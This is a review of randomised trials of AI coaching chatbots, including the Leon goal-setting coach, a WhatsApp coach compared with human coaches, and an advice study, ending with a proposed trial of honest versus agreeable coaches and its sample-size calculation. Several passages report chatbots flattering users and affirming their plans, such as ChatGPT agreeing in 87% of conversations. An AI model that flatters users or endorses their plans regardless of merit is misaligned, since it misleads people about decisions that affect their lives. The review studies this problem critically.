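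A transcript shows little about how the user took the reply. If the coach says "I wouldn't resign next week" and the user stops typing, they may be thinking it over or may have deleted the app. Even "thanks, that's helpful" doesn't show whether the user asked for their partner's reasons, kept the job, or was glad of it a year later. To find that out, a company has to follow users and compare them with people who didn't use the coach.

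## Testing whether an AI coach helps people change

A few research teams have compared people who used an AI coach with people who didn't, and followed up with both groups weeks or months later. The coaches seem to help somewhat, but the size of the benefit depends heavily on what the comparison group did instead.

### A career coach called Leon

Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné (2026), in *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability*, randomly assigned 517 employed adults in the UK and US to three ways of setting career goals for the coming month. One group typed in three goals. Another first answered written questions about their career, their priorities and what energised them. The third spent about 22 minutes discussing the same subjects with Leon, a chatbot coach built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. Two weeks later, everyone rated their own progress.

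The table shows how far Leon's users were ahead of the other two groups, in standard deviations.

| Measure | Ahead of the questionnaire | Ahead of no support |
|---|---|---|
| Would recommend it, straight afterwards | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Felt accountable, straight afterwards | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| Felt accountable, two weeks later | 0.09 (not significant) | 0.29 |
| Progress on goals, two weeks later | 0.08 (not significant) | 0.33 |

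Leon's users reported more progress than people who had no support, averaging 3.45 against 3.02 on a 7-point scale. But the questionnaire group averaged 3.34, so much of the benefit may come from thinking carefully about one's goals, which a questionnaire can also prompt. The trial doesn't show that Leon and the questionnaire are equally good, because with about 110 people in each group, the true difference could be from about 0.2 standard deviations in the questionnaire's favour to 0.35 in Leon's.

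Users had a much clearer preference. Straight after the session, they rated their willingness to recommend Leon at 6.8 out of 10, compared with 5.5 for the questionnaire. A company that ended an A/B test at that point would have chosen Leon and probably expected its users to achieve much more. Two weeks later, even the difference in willingness to recommend was no longer significant.

People who were more satisfied, as measured by how keen they were to recommend their method, also tended to make more progress (a correlation of .30). But as with human coaching, that may be because motivated people both like a coach more and work harder.

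The comparison with the questionnaire has two other weaknesses. First, Schimpf and colleagues could analyse only 323 of the 517 people. The app required at least 20 minutes on the questionnaire, and 53 of the 84 people who abandoned the first session were in that group. Those who stayed were probably more patient than average, which may have made the questionnaire look better than it is. Second, Leon let people turn to whatever mattered most to them, so about 40% of their goals had nothing to do with work, compared with 11% in the questionnaire group. This means the groups weren't always rating progress on the same kind of goal.

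### Feeling answerable to a chatbot

Leon's clearest advantage over the form was that it made people feel more accountable, meaning that they expected to have to answer for what they did about a goal. Schimpf and colleagues used a mediation analysis to estimate how much this contributed to progress. Leon raised felt accountability by 0.51 points more than the form did on a 7-point scale. Among people using the same method, each extra point of accountability went with 0.29 points more progress. Multiplying the two gives 0.15 points of progress through accountability (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.31). The total difference in progress between Leon and the form was 0.11 points, so on this calculation accountability explains all of it.

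The calculation is less secure than it sounds because the researchers randomised who talked to Leon, but not who felt accountable. Someone determined to find a new job may feel more accountable and also work harder, whatever the coach does. It is also slightly odd to explain a difference in progress that wasn't statistically distinguishable from zero.

It is still plausible that feeling accountable to an AI coach helps people change. Schimpf and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 138 experiments in which getting people to monitor their progress improved the outcome by 0.40 standard deviations, with larger effects when they also reported it to others. Leon asked follow-up questions and invited users to check in later, rather as a person interested in their progress would. But felt accountability among Leon's users fell by 0.63 points over the two weeks, and 19% of those who left usable feedback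 asked for reminders or check-ins. A coach probably has to initiate check-ins for the effect to last.

A coach can hold people accountable without flattering them. It could ask the café user, "You were going to find out what worries your partner. Did you?" But holding people accountable can also keep them committed to a bad plan. If the user's goal were "resign by Friday", a coach that made them feel accountable would make the mistake more likely, and the resignation would count as a success on a scale of goal progress. Trials of AI coaches mostly measure whether people did what they set out to do, so a coach that encouraged every plan could score quite well.

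### Human coaches and chatbots

*A randomised controlled comparison of the effectiveness of human and AI chatbot coaching* (de Haan, Terblanche and Nowack, 2026) found that human coaching worked but a chatbot didn't. The 114 participants were mostly middle and senior managers at an international education company. The researchers randomly offered them an hour a week for four weeks with an experienced coach over Zoom, a chatbot to use for an hour a week, or a place on a waiting list. The chatbot, which ran on WhatsApp, used generative AI to fit its questions to the conversation, but it was much less flexible than Leon because it followed a fixed script about setting goals.

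The table shows each group's advantage over the waiting list after a month, again in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Human coaching | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Success on first goal | 0.63 | 0.20 (not significant) |
| Success on second goal | 0.75 | 0.22 (not significant) |
| Lower stress | 0.52 | −0.01 (not significant) |
| Belief in one's own abilities | 0.58 | 0.66 |

The last row shows an advantage for the chatbot, but its users' scores had barely changed since the start (0.05), and the advantage disappeared when the researchers adjusted for other differences.

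Twelve of the 37 people in the chatbot group never used it, whereas only one of the 38 people offered a human coach didn't take it up. Four of those twelve asked for a human coach instead. Chatbot use averaged just under five sessions of about 18 minutes, or less than an hour and a half in total, compared with the four hours offered by human coaches. When the researchers left out people who hadn't used their coaching, the chatbot's advantage on the first goal rose to 0.42 but was still not significant. That figure is hard to interpret, because people who persist with a chatbot might have done well anyway.

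The trial is good evidence that managers didn't want this chatbot, but weaker evidence that it can't help. The researchers chose the sample size to detect an effect of 0.70, and with so few people the chatbot's true effect on the first goal could plausibly be anywhere from −0.25 to 0.65. The chatbot group also knew that colleagues were getting a human coach, and disappointment may have lowered their ratings. De Haan and colleagues doubt this, citing an experiment in which human coaches were just as effective when they posed as an AI. But the people who thought they had an AI were still getting a human's questions.

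De Haan and colleagues didn't preregister the trial, so readers can't check which analyses they had planned. They also had interests on both sides. De Haan works at a business school's coaching centre, while Terblanche develops AI and has a commercial interest in the chatbot, which makes a result against it somewhat more believable. Nowack has a commercial interest in one of the scales. The managers were mostly remote colleagues of de Haan, whom he could personally press to fill in questionnaires. The pressure did have one benefit, because every participant completed every questionnaire, including those who had given up on the coaching.

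Two of the three researchers had worked on earlier trials with a more favourable result. In *Coaching at Scale* (Terblanche, Molyn and colleagues, 2022), they tested Vici, a chatbot built only to help people pursue goals. They randomly assigned 268 business students in Britain to use Vici for six months or have no coaching. Goal attainment improved, but wellbeing, resilience and stress didn't. Only 75 of the 134 students assigned to Vici were left at the end, compared with 94 of the 134 without it. If students who made no progress were the most likely to leave, the results would have overstated Vici's benefit.

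A companion paper, *Comparing artificial intelligence and human coaching goal attainment efficacy* (Terblanche, Molyn and colleagues, 2022), compared these results with those of an earlier trial of human coaching and found Vici just as effective by the end. But participants weren't randomly assigned to a human coach or Vici. The human coaching ran from 2017 to 2018, and the Vici trial from November 2019 into the first months of the pandemic. The 2026 trial is smaller but makes a fairer comparison. Vici's users also had six months instead of one, and students may be more willing than busy managers to type to a chatbot.

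### Recovery without a comparison group

Hull and colleagues report much larger improvements among users of the wellness companion Ash than any of these trials found. Over ten weeks, average depression scores fell from 15.5 to 10.2 out of 27, and anxiety scores from 13.1 to 9.4 out of 21. These are drops of 0.93 and 0.79 standard deviations. The researchers note that psychotherapy averages about 0.6 and 0.5 in meta-analyses. But those averages compare treated patients with untreated ones, whereas the Ash figures compare users with their own earlier scores, so they include any recovery that would have happened without the app.

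Some improvement was likely even without Ash. Participants had to have at least moderate symptoms when they joined, and people often look for help when they feel worst. About a quarter were also in psychotherapy, and over a third were taking psychiatric medication. The 305 participants came from 1,808 user records, and the researchers could include only those who completed at least one later questionnaire. Hull and colleagues argue that the gains exceeded the usual improvement in other studies' control groups, but those groups weren't made up of people who had answered an advertisement for Ash and kept using it.

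Users' own ratings were also more positive than their symptom scores. By six weeks, only 4.6% reported no progress on the goals they had set. Yet the researchers, using a statistical model, placed 48% of users in a group whose symptoms and social support barely changed. Both figures may be accurate, since people can make progress on a goal without becoming less depressed. But an advertisement could use only the first figure and truthfully say that 95% of users made progress.

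### Following the advice

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI, has run the largest test of whether people act on a chatbot's advice and benefit from it. In the study, *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 British adults talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most were randomly assigned to discuss their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies.

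Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had sought personal advice said they had followed it. More than 60% did so even when the advice was consequential, hard to reverse or time-consuming. But the people who had sought personal advice felt no better than those who had talked about hobbies, and they had felt slightly worse straight after the 20-minute conversation, presumably because personal problems are less pleasant to discuss. People who followed the advice did feel better than those who didn't, but this was just as true of advice about hobbies.

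The researchers added a filter to catch harmful advice, so these conversations differed somewhat from ordinary ones. People weren't clearly more likely to follow advice when the AI scored higher on an overall measure of sycophancy, but they were when it scored higher on one component, flattering the user. The researchers ran that analysis after seeing the data and didn't vary flattery, so the link still needs to be tested. If it is confirmed, flattery would matter most when the advice is bad.

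People can say they followed advice even when it didn't change what they did. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) measured a choice with real money. They told participants that they might win £97 and asked how much they would give to a malaria charity. Some participants first discussed this with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody.

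People rated ChatGPT far above the human advisers, by 0.92 standard deviations for trustworthiness and 0.91 for how convincing its advice was. ChatGPT also affirmed what people wanted to do in 87% of conversations, while the human advisers did so in 47%. Yet average donations were £26 after talking to ChatGPT, £28 after talking to a person and £30 with no advice, and these differences could easily be due to chance.

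When the researchers asked the model to make the decision itself, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 tries. The sums it suggested in conversation averaged about £37, almost the same as the human advisers suggested. Maier and colleagues conclude that it adapted to the user's point of view. Advice close to what someone already planned will seem wise and easy to follow, but it won't change much about what they do. This may also explain some of the 75% in Luettgau's study, because some people may have "followed" advice to do what they already intended.

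There was no correct donation, so this experiment can't show whether anyone benefited. There are signs of a similar gap in exercise coaching, though. *Bloom* (2025), a paper on an AI coach for physical activity, reports that people's beliefs about exercise improved more when they had the AI. It also suggests that personalising the programme with AI may add little to short-term activity for people who do little exercise. Better beliefs may help them later, but a few weeks of enthusiasm can't establish that.

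### A trial that varies challenge

None of these trials varied how much the coach challenged people, and other long studies of chatbots have varied other things. In *Tailored to you*, a five-day study of relationship advice, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) varied how much the chatbot knew about the user. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) varied how strongly the chatbot sought a relationship with people, some of whom used it for a month. A more relationship-seeking AI improved their mood at the time but not their wellbeing in the long run. The closest test of challenge is the three-week study that compared agreeing, impartial and challenging chatbots. However, its challenging chatbot questioned everyone, and the study didn't track what people did about their problems.

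A useful trial would recruit adults who face a real decision in the next three months, such as whether to leave a job, and randomly assign them to three groups.

| Group | Acknowledges feelings | Challenges the plan | Checks in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest coach | Yes | When the facts call for it | Weeks 2, 6 and 10 |
| Agreeable coach | Yes | Only if someone's safety is at risk | Weeks 2, 6 and 10 |
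| Written questions | No | No | Weeks 2, 6 and 10, by form |

The honest coach and the agreeable coach should use the same model and the same warm tone, and write replies of similar length, so that they differ only in how much they challenge users. A third group answers written questions instead of talking to a coach. All three groups get the same check-ins, because accountability might otherwise explain the result. If the honest coach's users do better than the agreeable coach's, comparing both with the third group helps show whether honesty helped or agreement did harm. The agreeable coach should be no more flattering than products already on sale, and both coaches should stop coaching if a user is in crisis.

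Before random assignment, judges would read each person's plan and decide whether it calls for challenge or support. The researchers would also check a sample of conversations for challenges the coach missed or made without good reason, because a prompt meant to produce an honest coach may not work.

At the start, each participant would describe what a bad, an acceptable and a good result would look like. For the café user, a bad result might be having no wage and almost no savings, and a good one might be work they enjoy with the bills paid, whether they resigned or stayed. After three months, an interviewer who doesn't know which group the person was in would score what happened against these descriptions. This score would be the main outcome, because measuring whether people carried out their plans would count a reckless resignation as a success. The researchers should also record what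 people did, whether they regret it, how they feel and, with permission, what a partner thinks. They should ask about satisfaction straight after the first session, to see whether the coach people like best is the one that helps most.

Dropout needs its own measure, because a challenging coach might help people who stay but drive others away. Researchers should count people who stop using the coach separately from those who stop answering questionnaires. They should keep contacting both, as de Haan and colleagues did, and analyse everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to.

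The difference between two versions of one coach will probably be smaller than the 0.33 that separated Leon from no support, so the trial should be able to detect an effect of d = 0.2. With an effect that size, a random user of the better coach would do better than a random user of the other about 56% of the time. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs:

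n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² = 2 × 7.84 / 0.04 = 392

That many people must still be in the trial at three months. If a quarter stop answering the questionnaires, the trial must start with 523 people in each group, or about 1,570 in all. With losses as heavy as in the Leon trial, it would need nearly 1,900. These figures assume that the main comparison is between the two coaches and that the written questions are a secondary check. The numbers are large but not unrealistic, since Luettgau and colleagues recruited 2,302 people and about 95% of them came back. Akbulut and colleagues planned for 380 people per group even though they were looking for a larger effect, 0.30, because they wanted at least a 90% chance of finding it and corrected for testing several outcomes.

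The trial's ability to detect an effect depends on the mix of plans as much as the number of people. Suppose honest challenge improves the outcome by 0.4 for people whose plans need it and does nothing for the rest. If half the participants have such plans, the average effect is 0.2. If only one in ten does, the average falls to 0.04, and each group would need 9,800 people to detect it. The researchers should therefore use the judges' verdicts to recruit about equal numbers of people with doubtful and sound plans. The trial could then detect an effect of about 0.28 within each half, enough to notice if the honest coach helped people with doubtful plans but discouraged well-prepared people from pursuing good ones.

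With 523 people in each group, the trial could also detect a difference of about 8 percentage points in the share of people who stop using each coach, if around 30% stop overall. That would give a company a reasonable estimate of how many customers it would lose by offering an honest coach.

Three months is still early to judge some decisions. A user who resigned in the first week to open a café might not have opened it yet, so the researchers should contact everyone again after a year.
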